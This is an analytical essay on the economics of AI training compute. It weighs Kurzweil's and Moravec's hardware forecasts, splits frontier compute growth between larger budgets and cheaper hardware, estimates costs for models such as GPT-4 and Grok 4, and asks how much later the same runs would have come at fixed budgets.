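The second row adjusts for Kurzweil's switch to cheaper neural-network calculations, which he estimates put the trend about six years ahead. If the switch lowers the price of a calculation by the same proportion in 2010 and 2023, it doesn't affect growth. Moving the whole curve six years later is a stricter adjustment, and the predicted growth is still 4,900-fold.

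The discount matters more for the level that prices reached. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' data, the card with the best 32-bit price-performance is AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card from 2022. It performs 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar over two years of use, or 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000. That is 1/160 of the formula's value for 2023, but half of its value on the curve moved six years later. Nvidia's RTX 4090 performs about ten times as many operations per dollar with 4-bit numbers. Operations on 4-bit numbers are closer to the simple calculations Kurzweil had in mind, so it is fairer to compare them with the original curve, which is 16 times higher. At 37% a year, closing that gap would take about nine years.

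Both comparisons make the forecast look somewhat more accurate than it was. Kurzweil priced complete computers, while the price of a graphics card excludes the computer it runs in. Consumer cards are also a poor guide to the cost of training large models, which requires chips with more memory and faster connections. The H100, one such chip, provides 3.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000 at 16 bits if it costs $30,000, about 1/330 of the original curve's value for 2023.

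Moravec's forecast was much closer. He expected 10¹⁴ instructions per second to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, and the Radeon card provided two thirds of that speed in 2022 with 32-bit numbers. The RTX 4090 had already passed 10¹⁴ with 4-bit numbers. Graphics cards reach such speeds only when they can do the same operation on many numbers at once. The general-purpose robot programs Moravec described would not always allow that, but neural networks do, and for them hardware of roughly the power he specified arrived at roughly the price and date he gave.

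## How much of the growth was paid for by larger budgets?

Frontier training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of perhaps 1.4 to 1.5. Compute equals budget times compute per dollar, so budgets must have roughly tripled every year. The best-known direct estimate of training costs shows them growing by a factor of only 2.4 a year, which is not quite enough to account for the growth in compute.

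### Pricing a training run

The 2.4 figure comes from Cottier and colleagues. They started with 276 notable models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and kept the 41 that were in the top 10 by training compute at release. They also collected 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices for hardware.

The method starts with the cost of each chip once it is installed. This is usually the chip's price multiplied by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and then by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. An Nvidia A100 that sold for $15,000 in 2020 therefore comes to about $30,000.

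They assume that chips lose value at the pace at which price-performance improves, 0.14 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) or 38% a year. For one run, that gives:

amortised cost ≈ value of the hardware at the start × run length in years × 0.32

The 32% annual rate at which the hardware loses value is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, used $800 million of hardware, but the training run cost $40 million. Suppose the run took three months on A100s, which had been available for about 21 months when it began. The hardware would by then have been worth about $455 million. At 32% a year, it would lose 8% of that value, or $37 million, over the three months. Electricity accounts for most of the remaining $3 million.

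On average, the chips make up 44% of the cost of a run, the rest of the server 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. These figures leave out the data-centre building, so the true costs are higher. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers account for only 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. The omission affects the growth rate only if that share has changed.

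The 90% interval for the growth rate of costs is 2.0 to 2.9 times a year. Using rental prices instead gives a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, although the costs are about twice as high. Cost estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend, and may be wrong by a factor of three or four for models trained on Nvidia's chips. For example, the estimated cost of Meta's OPT model is about $2 million based on Meta's log, but $700,000 using the amortised method.

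### Does the figure include salaries?

The 2.4-fold annual growth in cost doesn't include staff. The summary of *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) describes it as growth in the hardware and energy cost of the final training run. Only a separate calculation for GPT-3, OPT, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra includes staff, and it also covers the computing for experiments. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of the whole project rose from $4 million to $90 million, while the staff share of the cost changed little.

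*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, gives a second estimate, based on 57 machines that were among the ten fastest AI supercomputers when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. The hardware cost of these machines grew 1.9 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 2.1. Pilz and colleagues offer two reasons why this is slower than 2.4 times a year: training runs have been getting longer, which raises the amortised cost of a run even on the same machine, and staff make up a growing part of the cost of AI development.

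Longer runs are a good explanation for the gap between 1.9 and 2.4. If runs lengthen by a factor of 1.4 each year, the figure that Pilz and colleagues use, then the 1.9 grows to about 2.7, which is more than enough to close the gap. Staff costs can't explain it, because the 2.4 figure excludes them.

Neither reason explains the gap with acquisition costs, which grew by a factor of 2.5 a year in Cottier and colleagues' sample and don't depend on run length. The most likely cause is which machines were counted. In 2019, the largest AI supercomputers were government machines for scientific research, such as Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which cost about $200 million. Few developers were spending close to that on a training run. A series that begins with Summit starts high and so grows more slowly. The performance of company-owned machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, against 2.5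 for all the leading machines, and their cost probably grew faster too.

### What newer models cost

Epoch AI keeps a list of training costs in 2023 dollars, calculated by the amortised method. The last column below divides compute by cost.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of final run | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
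| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | 7.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

Gemini looks cheap because Google trained it on its own chips, called TPUs. Nobody can buy these, so Cottier and colleagues estimated their cost to Google, at about $5,000 each.

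Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, which would cost $490 million at a rent of about $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on depreciation and electricity, gives the same total, including roughly $40 million for electricity. The chip-hour estimate is the weakest input because it relies on vague public statements by xAI. Combined with the estimate of training compute, it implies that the chips ran at 57% of their 16-bit peak speed, near the top of the usual range. xAI may have done part of the training with 8-bit numbers, or one of the two estimates may be off.

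OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, probably cost slightly less. Epoch AI assumes training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of each range (on a log scale) gives a cost of about $390 million, while the low ends together give $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion.

Both models cost more than the trend of 2.4 times a year would suggest. Projected forward from GPT-4, that trend gives a cost of about $300 million for July 2025. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the cost of the most expensive run on the list grew by a factor of 3 per year. Spending still fell short of what some in the industry expected. In April 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

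The list ends with Grok 4. Epoch AI's late-2026 summary page now puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year, but it doesn't give a method. The page with the list still has 2.4. Dividing the growth in compute on the summary page, 5 times a year, by the growth in price-performance gives a number close to 3.5, so the new figure may not be a separate measurement.

### The split between prices and budgets

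The simplest split gives budgets everything that price-performance doesn't explain. For models since 2018, compute grew 4.17 times a year. With price-performance at 1.37, the log share of cheaper hardware is

log(1.37) ÷ log(4.17) = 22%

and budgets get the other 78%, which implies that they grew 3.0 times a year. The choice of rates changes the result somewhat:

| Growth in compute | Growth in price-performance | Share of price-performance | Implied growth in budgets | Share left for budgets |
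|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.17× | 1.37× | 22% | 3.0× | 78% |
| 4.17× | 1.49× | 28% | 2.8× | 72% |
| 5× | 1.37× | 20% | 3.6× | 80% |
| 5× | 1.49× | 25% | 3.4× | 75% |

The 1.49 covers only 2023 to 2025, so applying it to the whole period since 2018 is generous to hardware.

This method counts any unmeasured growth as budget growth. The alternative is to use Cottier and colleagues' cost estimates. By those estimates, budgets grew 2.4 times a year, which accounts for 61% of the growth in compute. Cheaper hardware, at 1.37 times a year, accounts for another 22%. The remaining 17% is unexplained and is equivalent to growth of 1.27 times a year, which would compound to a factor of about four over six years.

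### Where the missing 17% might be

Shorter number formats could explain some of the gap. With the 16-bit price series, which grows by a factor of 1.43 a year, the share of compute growth attributed to price-performance rises from 22% to 25%. With the shortest-format series, which grows by a factor of 1.69 a year, it rises to 37%, which closes almost the whole gap. But few developers have trained large models in the shortest formats, so their contribution is probably closer to 3 percentage points than 15.

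Epoch AI roughly estimates that utilisation rose by a factor of 1.1 a year, which would account for about 7 percentage points of the growth, with an interval of 0 to 13.

The third possible explanation, which could explain the whole gap, is that the two growth rates describe different models. The compute growth rate of 4.17 times a year covers 2018 to 2024 and leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The cost data start in 2016, and the list that accompanies the cost growth rate of 2.4 times a year includes both AlphaGo models, at $500,000 and $600,000. They were by far the most expensive runs of their time on that list, and expensive early models make later growth look slower. With both models included, compute since 2018 grew only 3.3 times a year. Multiplying the 2.4 by the yearly price-performance gain of 1.37 gives 3.29, so no gap remains. Larger budgets then account for 73% of the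 growth in compute and better price-performance for 26%.

Including models trained on Google's TPUs affects the estimate just as much. When Cottier and colleagues excluded them, they found that costs grew by a factor of 3.0 a year, the same rate that the first method implies. But this leaves only 22 models, and their compute may not have grown by a factor of 4.17 a year.

Comparing two models on the same list avoids the problem of mismatched samples. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, compute rose about 1,600-fold, cost 250-fold and operations per dollar 6.5-fold. On a log scale, 75% of the growth came from larger budgets and 25% from more operations per dollar, which here includes any gains from number formats and utilisation. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the cost of GPT-3 is a rounded figure. If it was $1.5 million or $2.5 million, the budget's share would be 79% or 72%, respectively.

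These explanations can't all be fully right, because together they add up to much more than 17%. A reasonable estimate is that larger budgets paid for 60% to 80% of the growth and cheaper hardware for 20% to 30%. The comparisons that use the same models on both sides put the budget share in the upper half of its range, and the 61% figure is probably too low.

### Larger machines and longer runs

Because an amortised budget includes run length, some of that 60% to 80% went on time. To separate the two, one can use the growth in the cost of leading supercomputers as a stand-in for acquisition cost:

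| | Growth per year | Log share of growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the machine | 1.9× | 45% |
| Price-performance | 1.37× | 22% |
| Run length | 1.53× | 30% |
| Product of the three | 3.98× | 97% |

The three factors come from different studies, but their product is close to the right total. Dividing the implied budget growth by the growth in run length gives almost the same growth rate for the machine, 3.0 ÷ 1.53 = 2.0 times a year.

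The agreement is partly luck, because with the acquisition costs from Cottier and colleagues, which grew 2.5 times a year, the machine's share would be 64% and the three shares would add up to 116%. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, so the cost of the leading machines tracks the cost of the hardware in a run only if that ratio stays steady. The ratio seems to have stayed steady, since the performance needed grew 3.4 times a year and the performance available grew 3.0 times, a difference that is not statistically significant.

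On this evidence, spending on bigger machines was the largest of the three factors, accounting for a little under half of the growth, and longer runs contributed at least as much as cheaper hardware. For language models since 2020, run length would account for less of the growth and the machine for more, because their runs lengthened more slowly.

### GPT-4 and the twenty-million-dollar machine

Moravec thought in 1998 that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to develop one artificial human. That machine would cost about $37 million in 2023 dollars, because consumer prices rose by about 87% between 1998 and 2023. Epoch AI's cost figures are also in 2023 dollars, adjusted by the US consumer price index, according to Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025).

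The $40 million for GPT-4's training run is not directly comparable with the $37 million for Moravec's machine, because the first is an amortised cost and the second is the price of a whole machine. GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million, about 21 times as much as Moravec's machine. Three months of use would take about $3 million off the value of a new $37 million machine, and the amortised cost of GPT-4's training run was 13 times that.

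In 1998 dollars, the GPT-4 hardware comes to about $430 million, within the range of hundreds of millions of dollars or more that Moravec gave Villa for a crash programme.

OpenAI probably never paid the $800 million, because it trained its models in Microsoft's data centres. A developer that rents pays something closer to the amortised cost, as long as another company is willing to buy the machine and has other uses for it afterwards. xAI, by contrast, bought Colossus, the machine on which it trained Grok 4. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of its hardware at $7 billion as of March 2025, about 180 times the price of Moravec's supercomputer after adjusting for inflation.

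### The final run is a small part of research computing

These budgets cover only the final training run. Before it, developers run experiments, train smaller versions, generate data and abandon failed attempts. The smaller versions of GPT-3 used 14% as much compute as the main model. Smaller models took about 63% of the compute for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. Cottier and colleagues estimate from cases like these that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, with a median of 2.2.

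Company accounts suggest a much larger multiple. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on computing for research and development. Two of the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that had to publish their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

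| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the training compute of each model and converted it to dollars, assuming a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and fairly low utilisation. They counted models released about three months after the spending, to allow for the delay before release. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%.

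The OpenAI figure is based on press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years and doubled the $1 billion. Final runs would account for 12% of the total if OpenAI hadn't spread the research cost at all, and 8% if it had spread it over three years.

These are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully planned final run does.

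The multiples from the two studies differ partly because the studies count different work. Cottier and colleagues count the work that led to one model. Denain and Wu count a company's whole research programme, including work on models it never released, and compare it with the final runs of all the models it did release. Any single run accounts for an even smaller share of the programme's cost. GPT-4.5's, at about $390 million, would have been 8% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024.

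Salaries add to the cost of computing. MiniMax spent about 34 cents on staff for every dollar of research computing in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent about 39 cents in the first half of the year, according to figures Epoch AI took from their listing documents. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, according to press reports, and at most 71 cents on staff for every dollar of that. The 71 cents is an upper limit because the available total includes other expenses as well as staff.

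The log shares depend only on growth, so they would not change if the ratio of research computing to final runs were constant, but it may not be. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI notes that companies kept building infrastructure in the meantime, so more computing was available relative to the size of a run. A split based on final runs would show compute shrinking between those two models, even though OpenAI's total spending on computing was still roughly tripling each year.

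## How much later would the same training runs have come at fixed budgets?

One way to convert the budget's share of compute growth into years is to calculate how long falling prices would have taken to produce the same increase. Moravec did this in his model for Hanson, where the cost of computing halves every year and ten researchers sharing the computing of a thousand have enough hardware in year 14 instead of year 20.

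### How many years a larger budget buys

If the cost of a calculation halves every h years, a budget m times as large saves h × log₂(m) years, because a fixed budget needs log₂(m) halvings to catch up. Moravec's argument for waiting follows the same reasoning, but he slightly understated the gain by leaving the salaries of the other 990 researchers unspent. The 1,000 researchers and their machines cost $200 million a year. Ten researchers cost $1 million, so he could have spent the other $199 million on machines, about twice what he allowed, and saved one more year.

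Computing prices have fallen more slowly than Moravec assumed, which weakens his case for waiting. Price-performance has improved by 37% a year over the long run, doubling every 2.2 years. At that rate, a hundredfold larger budget allows the same training run 14.6 years earlier, compared with 6.6 years under his assumption. At 49% a year, the difference is 11.5 years.

The rate of improvement in performance per dollar has to be measured over a long period because it varies widely from year to year. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. Matching a hundredfold increase in budget through better chips alone would take 22 years at the first rate but only 7 at the second.

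Moravec later lengthened his forecast. Katja Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, reports that by 2009 he put home computers at about 10,000 MIPS and expected the gap to human level to close in 20 to 30 years. If his target was still 100 million MIPS, closing the gap would take 13.3 doublings at 1.5 to 2.3 years each. At that rate, a hundredfold larger budget would have saved 10 to 15 years of waiting for cheaper hardware.

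Grace also questioned Moravec's view that a machine mind makes economic sense only once it costs about $1,000. Spread over a few years of 40-hour weeks, that price comes to 16 cents an hour, and she thought such a machine could earn at least several hundred times as much. If buyers would pay 300 times Moravec's price, the date comes 8 years earlier at his halving time and 18 years earlier at the measured one.

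### GPT-4 on AlexNet's budget

At 33% utilisation, AlexNet's two chips performed about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in five and a half days. According to CSET, a large 2020 model used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. If that model was GPT-3, AlexNet used 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 40 million times as much as AlexNet, or 25.3 doublings.

If the budget had stayed at AlexNet's level, price-performance would have had to supply all 25.3.

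| Growth in price-performance | Where the rate comes from | Wait after 2012 | GPT-4's compute affordable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37× a year | Long-run measured rate | 56 years | 2068 |
| 1.49× a year | Chips bought in 2023–2025 | 44 years | 2056 |
| 1.69× a year | Shortest number formats | 33 years | 2045 |
| 2× a year | Moravec's model | 25 years | 2037 |
| Rising every year | Kurzweil's formula | 23 years | 2035 |

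Even if the price of computing had fallen as fast as Moravec and Kurzweil expected, a fixed budget would not have bought the training compute OpenAI used in 2022 until more than a decade later.

The dates are rough estimates. If the estimate of GPT-4's compute is off by a factor of 31, the limit of Epoch AI's margin of error, the first date moves by 11 years.

The starting budget matters even more, and AlexNet's was tiny. At GPT-4's 5.3 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, AlexNet's run would have cost about a dollar. Prices ten years earlier were about 23 times as high, so the amortised cost in 2012 was around $20. The table therefore shows when $20 would pay for GPT-4's training. Someone who kept buying two graphics cards and counted only the purchase price could also have run them for nearly nine months instead of five and a half days, which would shorten the first wait by about 12 years.

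More realistic starting budgets give much shorter delays. GPT-4's run cost 20 times as much as GPT-3's, so at the long-run rate, a laboratory limited to GPT-3's budget would have matched GPT-4's compute 9.5 years late. GPT-4's hardware cost about 21 times as much as Moravec's twenty-million-dollar supercomputer after inflation, so a laboratory limited to the price of that supercomputer would have matched GPT-4's compute just under ten years late, in about 2032.

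### GPT-4 at 2012 prices

In the reverse case, budgets grow but prices stay at their 2012 level. With prices 23 times as high, GPT-4's $40 million run would have cost about $930 million, and its $800 million of hardware about $19 billion. Older estimates of the price trend give similar figures. Epoch AI lists a doubling time of 2 years for Moore's law, which would put the cost of the run at $1.3 billion, and 2.32 years for the historical price-performance of ordinary processors, which would put it at $800 million.

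A budget that grows 2.4 to 3 times a year takes three or four years to grow 23-fold. If spending had kept to that pace, fixed prices would have delayed GPT-4's training run by that long, to 2025 or 2026. A budget fixed at AlexNet's level would have delayed it by 46 years.

Even with enough money to pay 2012 prices, the run might not have been possible, because it would have needed about 5 million graphics cards of the type used to train AlexNet, all working on one model for three months.

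### Better algorithms shorten the wait

These are delays in compute, but capability also depends on how well developers use it. Algorithmic efficiency improves when a new method reaches the same performance with fewer operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image recognition program to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Hardware performance per dollar, growing 37% a year, would explain only a 3.5-fold fall over those four years, but the cost fell 200-fold.

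In 2022 AlexNet's budget would have bought about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 1.7 million times too little for GPT-4. From then on, cheaper hardware and better algorithms close the gap together, and their continuous growth rates add:

delay = ln(1.7 million) ÷ (hardware rate + algorithm rate)

The hardware rate is 0.315, the natural logarithm of 1.37. The algorithm rate is much harder to measure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, as quoted in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 6 a year.

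Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method. They put 179 models on one scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average for three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because each family used one training recipe at several sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. But this result depends heavily on k. Using k from each family separately gives yearly factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

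| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Delay after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 46 years |
| 2.7× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 11 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 7 years |
| 50× | Ho and colleagues, top of range | 3 years |

With Moravec's supercomputer as the starting point, the delay falls from almost ten years to between 1.5 and 2.5 years at the two middle rates.

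*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get combined growth of 11.25 times a year. If investment stayed flat, combined growth would be 4.5 times a year, and ten years of progress would take 16.

The short delays estimated for AlexNet's budget are hard to believe. A delay of 11 years requires algorithms to cut the compute needed for GPT-4 more than 50,000-fold, to about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cautions that its data contain no direct observations of such large gains.

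### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 paper had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed innovations from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, all the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. Multiplying the separate reductions would have overstated the total, because the innovations' effects partly overlapped. In one comparison, multiplying them gave 21.7, while the measured gain was 7.9.

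They then compared increasingly large versions of the LSTM, a common type of language model before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending these trends to the compute of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage for an early form of Transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain at that scale, or 2.1 times a year. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, which both help more as models grow, contributed 88% of the gain on a log scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain was only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives in ten years.

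The large figure is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. It also depends heavily on how well LSTMs scale, which few researchers have studied. But the measured gap widened with model size, so a developer on a small fixed budget would probably have gained much less from algorithms than the leading laboratories did.

The fixed-budget calculation has a further problem, because GPT-4 is itself a Transformer and its 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP already reflects the gain from replacing the LSTM. To reach the same capability with less compute, a developer needs methods better than GPT-4's, and past rates of improvement may be a poor guide to those. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger Transformers of the same design seems to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with a plain Transformer. Gains that don't depend on scale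 were 2.6-fold in 11 years. If those gains alone had continued, the delay from AlexNet's budget would be 36 years.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across developers added a factor of only 7.5. It also finds that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, which seems to favour small budgets. But although small models have improved a great deal, some of that improvement may depend on large models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a bigger one, and somebody must first pay to train the bigger model.

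*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes the falling cost of running models mainly to distillation. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or about 3 after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the similarity between this rate and the rate for training as evidence that both are sound. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats it as a coincidence between unrelated processes. If it is a coincidence, the rate for running models is no guide to what developers would have achieved without large training budgets.

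Better data would have been easier to use on a small budget. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested old and new training data against old and new model recipes at small scale. It reports that, on a naive reading, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also considers this possible, and warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions can change efficiency estimates almost tenfold.

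### Who would have found the algorithms?

Researchers test new methods by training models, so smaller computing budgets could also have slowed the algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress. In the long run their model gives

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute

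where λ is the benefit of more experiments and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

At AlexNet's budget, this means that better algorithms would not have delivered GPT-4's capability any earlier than its training compute. From AlexNet to GPT-4, training compute grew at a continuous rate of 1.75 a year. Cheaper hardware alone would have provided 0.315, or 18% of that rate. If spending on experiments had also stayed fixed, algorithms would have improved at 18% of their actual rate too. Ten years of progress would then have taken 56 years, and GPT-4's capability and training compute would both have arrived in 2068.

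That is close to a worst case, because it leaves out the contribution of researchers' own work. When Whitfill and colleagues consider researchers as a second input, progress slows less if the number of researchers keeps growing. Their experiments show that, within two families of models, the length of software task a model can complete rises fairly steadily with training compute. This doesn't test the main assumption, because the same could be true if algorithms came mostly from people thinking.

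For a milder slowdown, they used OpenAI's projections, in which its spending on compute grows more slowly after about 2028. In their model, AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

Hardware might also have improved more slowly without demand from AI. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that specialised features such as shorter number formats raised price-performance by up to ten times. At the long-run rate, losing a tenfold gain would add about seven years to any of these delays. AI budgets did little to shape ordinary processors, so their progress is a rough guide to how hardware might have improved without that demand. At their doubling time of 2.32 years, AlexNet's budget would buy GPT-4's compute in about 2071, only three years later than in the main calculation. But Epoch AI also lists an estimate of 4.4 years for the doubling time, which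 would put the date after 2120.

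## Did falling prices cause budgets to grow?

Larger budgets accounted for 60% to 80% of the growth in frontier training compute. If budgets grew because computing became cheaper, as the feedback claim holds, then falling prices also caused part of that growth indirectly. Testing this claim requires knowing how strongly developers would have had to respond to prices to explain the growth in budgets, and whether their other reasons for spending more would still have led them to do so if computing had not become cheaper.

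### How strongly would buyers have to respond?

When the price of something falls, each unit costs less but people buy more units, so total spending can go either way. Economists measure the response with the elasticity of demand. For computing, one can write it as

elasticity = log(growth in computing bought) ÷ log(growth in computing per dollar)

Take a laboratory that buys 100 units of computing at $1 each, and suppose the price falls to 50 cents.

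| Units bought after the fall | Spending | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50 | 0 |
| 150 | $75 | 0.6 |
| 200 | $100 | 1 |
| 400 | $200 | 2 |

Cheaper computing raises spending only if the elasticity is above 1.

Since 2018, training compute has grown by a factor of 4.17 a year and price-performance by a factor of about 1.37. Price-performance therefore accounts for 22% of the growth in compute, measured in logs. If only the price had changed, the price elasticity of demand for compute would be 4.5, the inverse of that share. Each time the price halved, developers would have had to buy about 23 times as much compute and spend more than 11 times as much money.

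Over the previous decades the same number was close to 1. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* prices a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the hardware of three different years. On ENIAC, the US Army's computer of 1946, the run would have cost about $9 × 10²¹ in today's money, or 70 million times the world's yearly output. On Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012, it would have cost $12 billion. On rented H100s in 2026 it costs $105 million, assuming a rent of $1.50 an hour. (At the $2.40 that SemiAnalysis's survey found in April, it would be $168 million.)

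MIT FutureTech then compares these falls in cost with growth in "investment" of 1.5 times a year before 2012 and 4.3 times a year since. Those are almost certainly growth rates for training compute, because they match the ones that Sevilla and colleagues found. The article also gives the fall in cost between 1946 and 2012 as 719 trillion-fold, when its own inputs give 719 billion. With both points corrected, the comparison becomes more useful:

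| | Growth in computing per dollar | Growth in training compute | Implied growth in budgets | Elasticity if only price mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–2012 | 719 billion-fold | 420 billion-fold | 0.6-fold | 1.0 |
| 2012–2026 | 114-fold | 740 million-fold | 6.5 million-fold | 4.3 |

The table is rough because it extends both growth rates a few years past the data. But the budget figure is believable. AlexNet's run cost about $20, and multiplying that by 6.5 million gives $130 million, which is within a factor of four of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

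For 66 years, budgets hardly changed while the price of computing fell by a factor of hundreds of billions. Budgets then grew by a factor of millions while the price fell about a hundredfold. A simple response to prices can't explain both periods. Either something else changed around 2012, or buyers respond to prices very differently once computing is cheap enough.

### The case for a threshold

The second possibility is the better version of the feedback claim, and Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, gives it some support. Kurzweil describes visiting Frank Rosenblatt in 1964. Rosenblatt had built the Perceptron, a single-layer neural network that could recognise printed letters but failed when the size or font changed. Rosenblatt thought that adding layers would fix this, but he hadn't tried it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single layer could not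 solve certain simple problems, and by Kurzweil's account most of the funding for neural networks disappeared.

Researchers could not get enough computing power and training data for networks with many layers until around the mid-2010s. Kurzweil writes, "Finally it was cheap enough". By his figures, a dollar bought 2.8 billion times as much computing in 2016 as in 1969.

This would explain how budgets can rise suddenly while prices fall steadily. Below the threshold, cheaper computing improves a poor neural network only slightly, and nobody pays more for it. Once the price is low enough for a few researchers to get a striking result on ordinary equipment, companies see what larger runs might do. AlexNet was trained on two consumer graphics cards in 2012. Sevilla and colleagues' series of exceptionally large models, mostly trained by companies, begins three years later.

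Kurzweil makes only the first half of this argument. He explains what cheap computing made possible, but mentions money only as a sign of how far the field has grown since the 1950s. He reports that companies worldwide invested $189 billion in AI in 2022, thirteen times as much as a decade earlier, which is growth of 29% a year. Training budgets growing 2.4 times a year would have increased about 6,300-fold over the same ten years, so the growth in total AI investment explains little of their growth. Training runs must have taken a rapidly growing share of that investment.

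One of Kurzweil's comparisons also includes a larger budget, though he doesn't mention it. He compares the PDP-1 of 1959, which performed about 100,000 operations a second, with a Google Cloud machine of 2023 that performed 2.6 × 10¹⁹, or 260 trillion times as many. But he says that a dollar bought only about 1.6 trillion times as much computing, so the newer machine must have cost roughly 160 times as much as the PDP-1. Matching its speed would take about 26,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit speed. On a log scale, cheaper computing accounts for 85% of the increase in speed over those 64 years, and the larger budget accounts for 15%.

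The timing is a problem for the threshold explanation, though. If computing per dollar grew at its long-run rate of 37% a year, computing cost about nine times as much in 2005 as in 2012. AlexNet's training run would then have cost about $180 in 2005, which almost any university could have paid. On two 2005 cards of the same price as AlexNet's, the run would have taken about 50 days instead of five and a half.

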